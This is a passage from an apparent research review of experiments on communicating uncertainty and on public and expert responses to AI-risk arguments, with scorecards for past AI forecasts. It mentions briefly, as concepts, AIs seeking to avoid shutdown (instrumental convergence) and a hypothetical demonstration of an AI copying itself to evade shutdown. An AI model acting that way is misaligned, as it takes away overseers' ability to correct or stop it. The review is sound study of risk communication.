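| Estimate and vague sentence | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 65% of the time, a random reader of the vague sentence would trust the figure less than a random reader who saw no warning. This would be 54% for an effect of −0.15, 51% for −0.03, and 50% for no effect.

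The sentence with the words "somewhat higher or lower" created about twice as much doubt as the range. *Paper Summary*, by the forecasting project AI Impacts, suggests that people may overestimate the uncertainty when they read only that some exists. That seems likely, because the sentence leaves readers to imagine the size of the error.

Small differences in wording mattered too. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 didn't significantly reduce their trust in the figure, but giving only the range did. Calling the figure "estimated" did no harm, but it didn't make readers any less certain either.

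In the fifth experiment, 1,531 people on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. This is reassuring, though the range was very narrow and the people who chose to take part already trusted the statisticians.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no clear effect on trust in its source. Adding a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered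 trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

A second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, included a forecast. Half the participants read about daily deaths over the past week, and half read a prediction of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Some of the second group also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Ranges didn't significantly lower trust in the figure or its source in either group. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure, but this time not in the source.

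### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) tested whether people dislike uncertainty itself, which would lead them to dislike a forecaster who says that a team has a 57% chance of winning. In its 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events such as baseball games.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants rated advisers who began with "I am not sure, but I think" as less competent and trustworthy than those who said, "The Chicago Cubs will win this game." But participants didn't penalise advisers who gave a 57% chance, called the Cubs "more likely" to win or predicted a range of scores. When choosing between two advisers, most participants preferred the one whose advice was uncertain.

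"I am not sure" expresses an adviser's own doubt, but an adviser can give a 57% chance for a game and be quite confident that the figure is right, particularly if it comes from betting odds, as it did here. The exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked even from advisers who otherwise seemed confident.

This suggests that the "epistemic status" notes on some AI essays reduce readers' trust when they say that the author is tired and no expert, because this makes the author seem unsure. Adding that the author is 70% sure of a claim should do no harm, since it only expresses uncertainty about the advice.

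Ratings don't show whether people will act on advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 further studies, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, and paid the 17,615 participants for accuracy. In most of the studies, participants made their own forecast, saw someone else's, and chose which one would determine their bonus. For example, some might see only a best guess of 45 total points for a football game, while others also saw a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

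People were about three percentage points more likely to choose a forecast that came with an uncertainty range. The effect appeared in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. In the one study that compared ranges of two widths, people followed advice with a 95% range as often as advice with a narrower 75% range.

However, ranges also made bad advice more persuasive. In one study, the adviser's guesses were random, and participants chose them 35.4% of the time when they came with a range, compared with 31.1% when they didn't. Readers seem to treat a range as a sign of competence, even when the author isn't competent.

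### Telling readers that the evidence is weak

A range shows how far off a figure might be if the method behind it is sound. Readers also need to know when the evidence itself is poor, and the loss of trust from admitting this is clearer.

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevented infection. Readers who saw the quality of evidence labeled "low" trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than those who saw no label, and they thought eye protection less effective. The label "high" made no significant difference, so people seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise.

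Authors with weak evidence therefore have an incentive not to disclose its strength, because readers will then trust them roughly as much as authors with strong evidence. Rubrics that grade the evidence on AI risk remove this advantage, and authors who use them may look less reliable than those who don't.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read how many people died out of every 100 who tested positive for COVID-19. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain and "could be high or could be low". In the second study, this statement reduced trust in the information by 0.36 standard deviations, and people who read it were less willing to use the figure in decisions.

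The third study compared all the labels and found that readers trusted evidence of unknown quality 0.38 standard deviations less than high-quality evidence, but only 0.09 more than low-quality evidence. Readers who took "could be high or could be low" to mean an even chance of each should have been about halfway between, so most seem to have assumed the quality was low. Adding a reason for a low rating, such as a lack of data, made no reliable difference.

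These studies measured trust in the information, not in the people who provided it, so much of the loss is appropriate. Readers should rely less on weak evidence. But an author who knows the evidence is of moderate quality should say so, because readers may take "we don't know how good it is" to mean that it is bad.

### What readers already believe

*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the United States in which communicating uncertainty had an average effect on trust near zero, because two large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

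In the larger study, 1,001 people first said whether they believed extreme weather had become more common since 1900. They then read that hurricanes either had or hadn't become more frequent, with or without an explanation of why the evidence was uncertain. On average, the explanation hardly changed trust in the information. But the results imply that the explanation lowered trust by about 0.38 standard deviations among readers whose beliefs matched the evidence unusually well (one standard deviation above average), and raised trust by about 0.42 among those whose beliefs matched the evidence unusually badly.

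People on both sides of the climate debate reacted this way, depending on which message they read. An experiment in which 601 people read messages about whether COVID-19 vaccines cause a form of facial paralysis produced a similar pattern, but it was clear only for the message that reported no link.

By contrast, earlier work by van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted a migration figure, but not how they reacted to uncertainty about it. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in that work weren't controversial enough. This is plausible, since a migration figure doesn't show that anyone's opinion of immigration is wrong.

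If the pattern holds for AI, a cautious report on the danger will lose some trust among people who are already worried and gain some among sceptics. An author who writes mainly for supporters would hear complaints about hedging and might wrongly conclude that everyone dislikes it. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared balanced messages with persuasive ones. Sceptical and neutral readers trusted the balanced messages more, and supporters trusted both equally.

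Readers who trust a message more don't necessarily agree with it more. When people read that hurricanes had become more frequent, they were less likely to believe it if the message expressed uncertainty, whatever they had thought before. Sceptics were less convinced by the uncertain message even though they trusted it more.

### Where the findings conflict

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews this research and divides uncertainty into three types: margins of error, gaps in knowledge, and disagreement.

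Stating a margin of error usually doesn't reduce readers' trust, but there are exceptions. In one experiment, people found a source less credible when it gave a range for the risk of an acne medicine's side effects. A narrow range reduced the credibility of a drug company but not of a local clinician. Kerr and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths said they had less trust in scientists in general. Findings on the width of the range also conflict. People relied more on others' estimates of the calories in food when the ranges were narrow, but Gaertig and Simmons found that width made no difference to their participants.

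Results are more mixed when scientists admit gaps in their knowledge. College students reading news about cancer research put more trust in scientists who mentioned the limits of their own studies. When researchers repeated the experiment in shopping malls, mentioning these limits raised the credibility of the journalists but not of the scientists. In another experiment, a scientist lost trust by saying that an estimate of how many people develop long COVID was "of limited significance". Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the caveat was too strong. Readers could reasonably wonder why the scientist had mentioned the estimate at all.

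The results may be mixed because readers judge honesty and competence separately. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information and Subsequent Treatment Decision Making?* cites a study in which 66% of participants thought a source more honest for discussing uncertainty. Admitting doubt can also make a source seem less competent to some people, so the overall effect on trust may depend on which quality readers were unsure about.

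Disagreement among experts has the most consistent effect on readers' trust, and usually lowers it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review, gives the example of whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease. People trust a source less when half the experts assert a link and half deny it than when all of them agree that the answer is uncertain. Experts on AI risk do disagree, so an author can't avoid this loss of trust without misleading readers.

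Authors sometimes try to limit the loss of trust by saying that uncertainty is normal. In a Spanish experiment about a fictional flu outbreak, people trusted the health ministry less when it admitted uncertainty, even if it added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. Warning people before advice changes may work better. People who read in advance that COVID-19 guidance would change as science progressed judged experts less harshly when it did.

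### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Most of these experiments end within minutes, before anyone learns whether the claim was true. A confident author may be trusted at first but lose more trust later. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with Charlotte Dries, reports that some experts think this happened during the pandemic, when officials hid their doubts about the data and then the evidence changed.

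Experiments support this explanation. Gretton and Mastroianni describe one by Batteux and colleagues in which a government representative announced how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Admitting uncertainty didn't necessarily reduce trust at first. When participants later learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced, their trust fell, but it fell less among those whose announcement had admitted uncertainty.

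*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reports the same pattern for automated advisers. At first, people trusted an adviser equally whether or not its advice came with a measure of uncertainty. After a mistake, they trusted the adviser that gave the measure 0.43 points more than the one that didn't, and they still trusted it more at the end of the experiment.

People punish false confidence, but only if they discover it. Earlier research cited by Gaertig and Simmons found that people often prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when it's hard to check who was right.

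Suppose, using invented numbers, that an author who admits doubt immediately loses 0.2 points of readers' trust. If the claim later proves wrong, a confident author loses 1 point and a cautious one loses a further 0.5. On average, caution then preserves more trust only if there is more than a 40% chance that readers will see the claim fail, because 40% of the 0.5 points saved is 0.2. That chance will soon exceed 40% for a weather forecaster, but probably never will for someone writing about extinction by 2070. An author can strengthen the incentive to be honest by including claims that readers can check within a year or two.

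Caution can also protect authors who don't deserve it. Someone who writes only that AI "could" be dangerous will never have to admit a mistake. If they instead forecast a 20% chance, readers can add the forecast to the author's record and use that record to judge the author's calibration.

### From unemployment figures to future AI

Unemployment statistics come from an official body with an established method, and their ranges mainly show how far the survey's estimate might be from the true figure. In forecasts about future AI, the larger doubt is usually about the method itself. The *AI 2027* model gave wide ranges for its dates, but those ranges assumed that the model had roughly the right form, which its critics disputed. The experiments on weak evidence are therefore more relevant here than the experiments on ranges, and their results are less encouraging.

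AI Impacts concludes from the 2020 experiments that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty, but notes that they didn't test probabilities for beliefs, such as a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Gaertig and Simmons did test probabilities, but for baseball games, where readers know that professionals calculate odds and that the result will be clear by the end of the day. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* suggests that years of seeing chances of rain may have made people more tolerant of uncertainty in weather forecasts than in longer-term climate forecasts.

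Ranges in forecasts about future AI can also be far wider than those tested. The odds at the top of Kerr and colleagues' range of 10 to 34% are about five times those at the bottom, compared with 891 times for a range of 1 to 90%. Nobody in these experiments saw a range nearly that wide, and a reader who did could reasonably conclude that the author doesn't know.

A range that wide sometimes summarizes what different experts think, rather than one author's uncertainty. It then shows disagreement, which tends to reduce trust more than a margin of error does. An author should say which of the two the range represents. An author describing a personal credence can give one number and explain how stable it is, for example "about 10%, though a good argument could move me to 3% or 30%". This keeps the best guess that readers in the unemployment experiment seemed to need, and it admits the doubt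 without the words "I am not sure".

A very wide range of probabilities can still support a firm recommendation. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes a hypothetical patient with chronic pain who learns that a drug has somewhere between a 10 and a 70% chance of helping. The patient may be quite certain they want to try it. Likewise, an author who can only place the risk from AI between 1 and 90% can argue confidently for measures that make sense at either end of that range, such as a duty to report serious accidents.

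## How readers respond to arguments about AI risk

Some researchers have shown people arguments or stories about AI risk and measured the effect. Most of these studies are small or have no comparison group. They also measure different things, such as how likely readers think a catastrophe is, how worried they are, or whether they would sign a petition. People can change on one of these measures without changing on the others.

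### Arguments and counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest round. People estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

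In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

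That effect is tiny and may not be real. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would happen about 7% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about 1% of the time, so the drop in the first round is harder to attribute to chance. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so something else about the first round may have contributed.

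Readers in that round also saw objections without replies. One commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection, which might cancel the drop in readers' estimates. This matters to any author who lists objections to seem fair but doesn't answer them. If the objections are good, though, readers should lower their estimates.

The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers most often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

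Across all formats, the median starting estimate was 11% and the average was 24%. A commenter doubted that the typical American really expects a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe, because the world would look quite different if they did. Asking about the danger may suggest to people that it is likely. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this by asking people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counting how many mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. This method measures whether people think of AI at all, but not how likely they think the danger is.

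One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was third worst at raising their risk estimates. They may have been rating the claim about music itself, which is convincing. The ratings are also a poor guide to whether readers accepted the conclusion. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their risk estimate from 26% to 0%.

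The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising readers' estimates of the risk, although advocates use it constantly. Its example of the probability experts assign to extinction was 5%, and a commenter pointed out that people who started with a higher figure may simply have moved towards that number. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human activities getting out of control, for example because AI makes everything happen faster. Arguments that AIs would be like a rival species did less well. This ranking is very rough, with only about 45 people per argument.

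### An evening at Harvard

A live speaker can answer objections as they come up. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report survey answers from 89 of about 180 attendees, all of whom responded both before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The median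 rose from 50% to 70%, which was the smallest increase possible because the middle ranges were 20 points wide.

Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

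Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who already knew a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. So the result isn't strong evidence that experts react differently from other well-informed people.

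The audience was unusual from the start. Its mean estimate was 50.5%, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, although they were not told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. People who attend an evening talk with this title are presumably more open to its message than most.

The study also had no control group, so we don't know how much estimates would have changed after a different talk, or after no talk. Some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If many of them left because they weren't convinced, the true average change was smaller.

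Finally, the speaker and the moderator wrote the study. They disclose this and discuss most of the other problems, but it would be better if someone with no stake in the talk repeated the study. Still, the increase shows that raising objections doesn't always reverse an argument's effect, though it seemed to in the first AI Impacts round. The difference may be due to Soares's chance to reply or to the friendlier audience.

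### Studies with larger samples

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

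In two experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so some may have decided that AI was more powerful without expecting it to kill anyone.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, though critics often complain that it does. Participants considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones whichever headlines they read.

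Longer texts can also change people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, people had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether people changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to most arguments about extinction.

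The questions about testing and control differed before and after the reading, which could account for part of any change in the answers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as how models "think". This wording made little difference to their opinions.

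The reputation of the publisher may matter more. *AI x-risk in the news* compares people's concern before and after they saw various news items, and reports an average increase of more than 2.5 points out of 10 for an item from *The Economist*. The paper suggests that trusted outlets have more influence. But each outlet's item was different, so the one from *The Economist* may have been more persuasive in itself. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names.

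### Being believed and getting people to act

Campaigners usually want people to act on an argument as well as believe it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and favour building public pressure for AI regulation.

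An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents each answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

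This doesn't show that people disbelieve the messages about extinction. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, but see no way that a petition could help. The same person might sign a petition about jobs because a friend has just lost theirs. To act on a claim, people have to believe it, care about it, think it is urgent and expect their action to make a difference.

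The method also ranks messages without showing how well any of them works. A message about extinction could come last if 35% of people would act on it and 40% would act on one about jobs, but it could also come last if those figures were 1% and 3%.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the poor result on people's reluctance to think about death, their weak grasp of exponential growth and their lack of comparable personal experience. They think *AI 2027* got attention without much public action partly because readers found such rapid growth unrealistic. These are reasonable guesses, but the researchers didn't show anyone the scenario, and they acknowledge having no direct experiments on these effects for AI.

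People who reject a claim about extinction often turn out to be objecting to its importance. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* concerns a sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,101 Americans, 342 disagreed. Researchers sorted their explanations by theme, and some fitted more than one:

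| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The comparison with nuclear war seems to have provoked many of the objections. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Some objectors might have accepted that AI was dangerous if the sentence hadn't ranked it beside other dangers. Climate change also came up often, and younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more.

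People who said "not yet" mostly treated that as a complete answer. One mentioned that Siri couldn't even take down a text message reliably. An author who replies with more evidence that a superintelligence would be dangerous has missed their point. They need a reason to prepare before the danger arrives. (The comments date from 2023, so this objection may be less common now that AI can do so much more.)

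Few people mentioned science fiction. This should reassure writers who worry about sounding like a film, although the sentence these people read contained no story. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing. For example, someone who says that humans will always control AI might accept a good reply and then raise another objection.

### A story about one person

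Stories seem to worry people more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each text described a single victim, and the other gave figures for the scale of the problem.

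Both versions increased concern, but the one about a single victim increased it slightly more, by 0.06 on the study's measure. Readers found the single-victim version more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis, vividness accounted for almost all of the difference. That explanation is plausible, but people who were more worried for other reasons may have called the story vivid.

The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others were based on news reports, so readers didn't need a real case to be moved. But the study measured concern, not whether readers thought the events were likely, and people can be upset by a story without believing that anything like it will happen.

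It also compared one victim with many, which is different from comparing a story with an argument. An author could describe a single victim in an argument, or write a scenario that contains only governments and companies.

### What experts make of the arguments

Experts are harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

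People who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AIs more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about the danger. The sample included safety researchers, many of whom probably chose the field because they were already concerned. The link is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

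Even so, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, at least a fifth of the experts must have held both opinions. An author who treats everyone in the 43% as an opponent will lose some potential allies.

Spending more time on the arguments doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts who discussed AI risk for eight weeks in 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because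 policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, which was unrelated to the debate.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would take more notice if testers showed that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. An author writing for such readers would do better to describe a demonstration, or say what one would look like, than to add another premise.

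The sceptics also cared about the danger. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups' median probabilities for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were 30% and 40%.

### The experiment that nobody has run

None of these studies varied how confident the author sounded. Kestin and Soares asked audience members how confident they were in their own estimates, and this confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5. We can't tell from their results whether a more hesitant speaker would have persuaded more people or fewer.

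Field came closest to comparing a scenario with an abstract argument. He randomly assigned participants to read a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an argument by computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers liked Russell's text best, but no text changed opinions significantly more than any other.

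Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to have a good chance of being detected, and few texts have that large an effect. The readings also differed in author, subject and style, so even a clear difference between them wouldn't have shown whether stories work better than arguments.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), a University of Michigan study on other subjects, offers a better model. Some people used an AI to help them write a story about their own life under a future policy. Others read an ordinary short account of the same future or wrote about something unrelated. The personal stories made the risk feel closer than the ordinary account did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite cybersecurity. But they changed attitudes to policy by only 0.16 for science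 funding, compared with 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity.

Researchers could take a single claim, such as that a company will lose control of an AI system by 2040, and write it up as both an argument and a scenario. The two texts would be the same length and contain the same facts and causes. Each would have three versions: one in which the author is almost certain, one in which the author gives a 10% chance and explains the main doubt, and one that doesn't mention confidence. Six groups would each read one version, and a seventh would read something unrelated.

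Afterwards, participants would enter a probability for the claim, rate their trust in the author and say whether they would do anything about it. Researchers should ask again a month later, because an effect that fades overnight matters much less. With 400 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. The total would be 2,800 people, fewer than in any of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments.

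Analysts who test a text on readers would need to interpret changes in the readers' probability estimates carefully. A reader who starts at 24% and trusts an author who says 10% should lower their estimate, so a fall wouldn't mean that the text had failed. Checking whether readers moved towards the author's number would be more useful.

The researchers should also write a flawed version of each of the six texts, with one step that doesn't follow. If readers notice the flaw in the argument but miss it in the scenario, stories make bad reasoning harder to notice. If they miss it in both, readers' belief in either kind of text is poor evidence that its reasoning is sound.

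## How earlier arguments about future AI have turned out

Some arguments about future AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. This comparison tests whether they were accurate, whereas experiments on readers only test whether people believe them. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He and his co-authors published *AI 2027* twenty months ago.

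### How to grade a scenario

A grader first has to decide which sentences are predictions. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, counted 35 in the parts of Kokotajlo's essay about 2022 to 2024. One was "the hype is building", which is hard to prove wrong. Spicer also had an AI model list the predictions. It found two that Spicer had missed and grouped several claims about the size, cost and training time of the largest models. If the size was right and the other two were wrong, one grader could record a partial success and another could record one success and two failures.

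A prediction's difficulty matters too, since anyone can predict that AI companies will release new models. Spicer gave each prediction 0 to 2 points for correctness, rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and multiplied the two. This is fairer than counting correct predictions, but it rewards wild guesses. A prediction of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of being right scores 2.5 points on average, while a prediction of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right scores only 2.

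Ambiguous claims are also hard to grade. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name. Its author judges unclear claims by what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, rather than by the reading that is easiest to defend now. The rule is sensible, but the author admits that it made a real difference to the scorecard's only "Wrong" grade.

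Who does the grading also matters. Kokotajlo has graded both of his own scenarios. Spicer is an outsider, but spent only about an hour on the scores and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

When a forecast includes numbers and dates, analysts can measure how far off it was instead of only marking it right or wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the "pace" of progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI reached that value only in October. Two months of predicted growth took about six, so the pace on this measure was about a third.

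The same pace can be applied to the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that a single pace applies to the whole scenario and stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect a constant pace, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. Adjusting for that slowdown, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

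### What 2026 Looks Like

Spicer's results for the 2021 essay were:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo offered his story as one way things might go, so getting 19 of 35 predictions right is impressive. As usual, the predictions were less accurate further into the future, with one error in nine for the first year and five in 16 for the third.

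The best predictions were about technology. Kokotajlo expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then have them write "notes to self" before answering, and later combine them into groups that check each other's work. The notes are now called chain of thought, and the groups are called agent frameworks. He also predicted that by 2023 the largest models would earn back their training costs within a year or so, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A commenter on Spicer's review pointed to a model trained that year with about 3 × 10²⁵.

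In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says that he simply asked what the obvious next step would be at each stage, and that he got somewhat lucky with the exact years.

He did much worse on politics and culture. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet so divided that different ideological groups used entirely separate technology. Neither happened on the scale he described. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong" about AI persuasion, but also that its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. He may be right that good data doesn't exist, but without it nobody can count the prediction as a success.

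Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the technical forecasts held up and the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Spicer had the same impression after skimming the list. Some of Kokotajlo's forecasts don't fit this pattern. He correctly made the political prediction that America would limit chip exports to China, though he expected the limits in 2024 and they came in 2022. He wrongly predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024 and that companies would train AI assistants on video games. He now thinks he should have done more rough arithmetic on games, which are expensive for a language model to process and wouldn't have earned much money.

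### AI 2027 so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the scenario's numerical measures were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. By August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
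| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Even the assessment in the first row depends on who grades it. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model 80%, and calls the 82% that a newer model scored in late September "remarkably close". The 80% probably differs from the figure in that row because developers report a higher score when a model can make several attempts.

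Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in early 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in an incorrect graph on the team's website. If the team had kept using that graph, it would have graded the model as wrong about growth that the model had predicted almost exactly.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gave 75%, while averaging the categories gave 58 to 66%. The authors used the lower result because they thought computing power shouldn't count for nearly half the grade. That seems right, and it is reassuring that they chose the less flattering figure.

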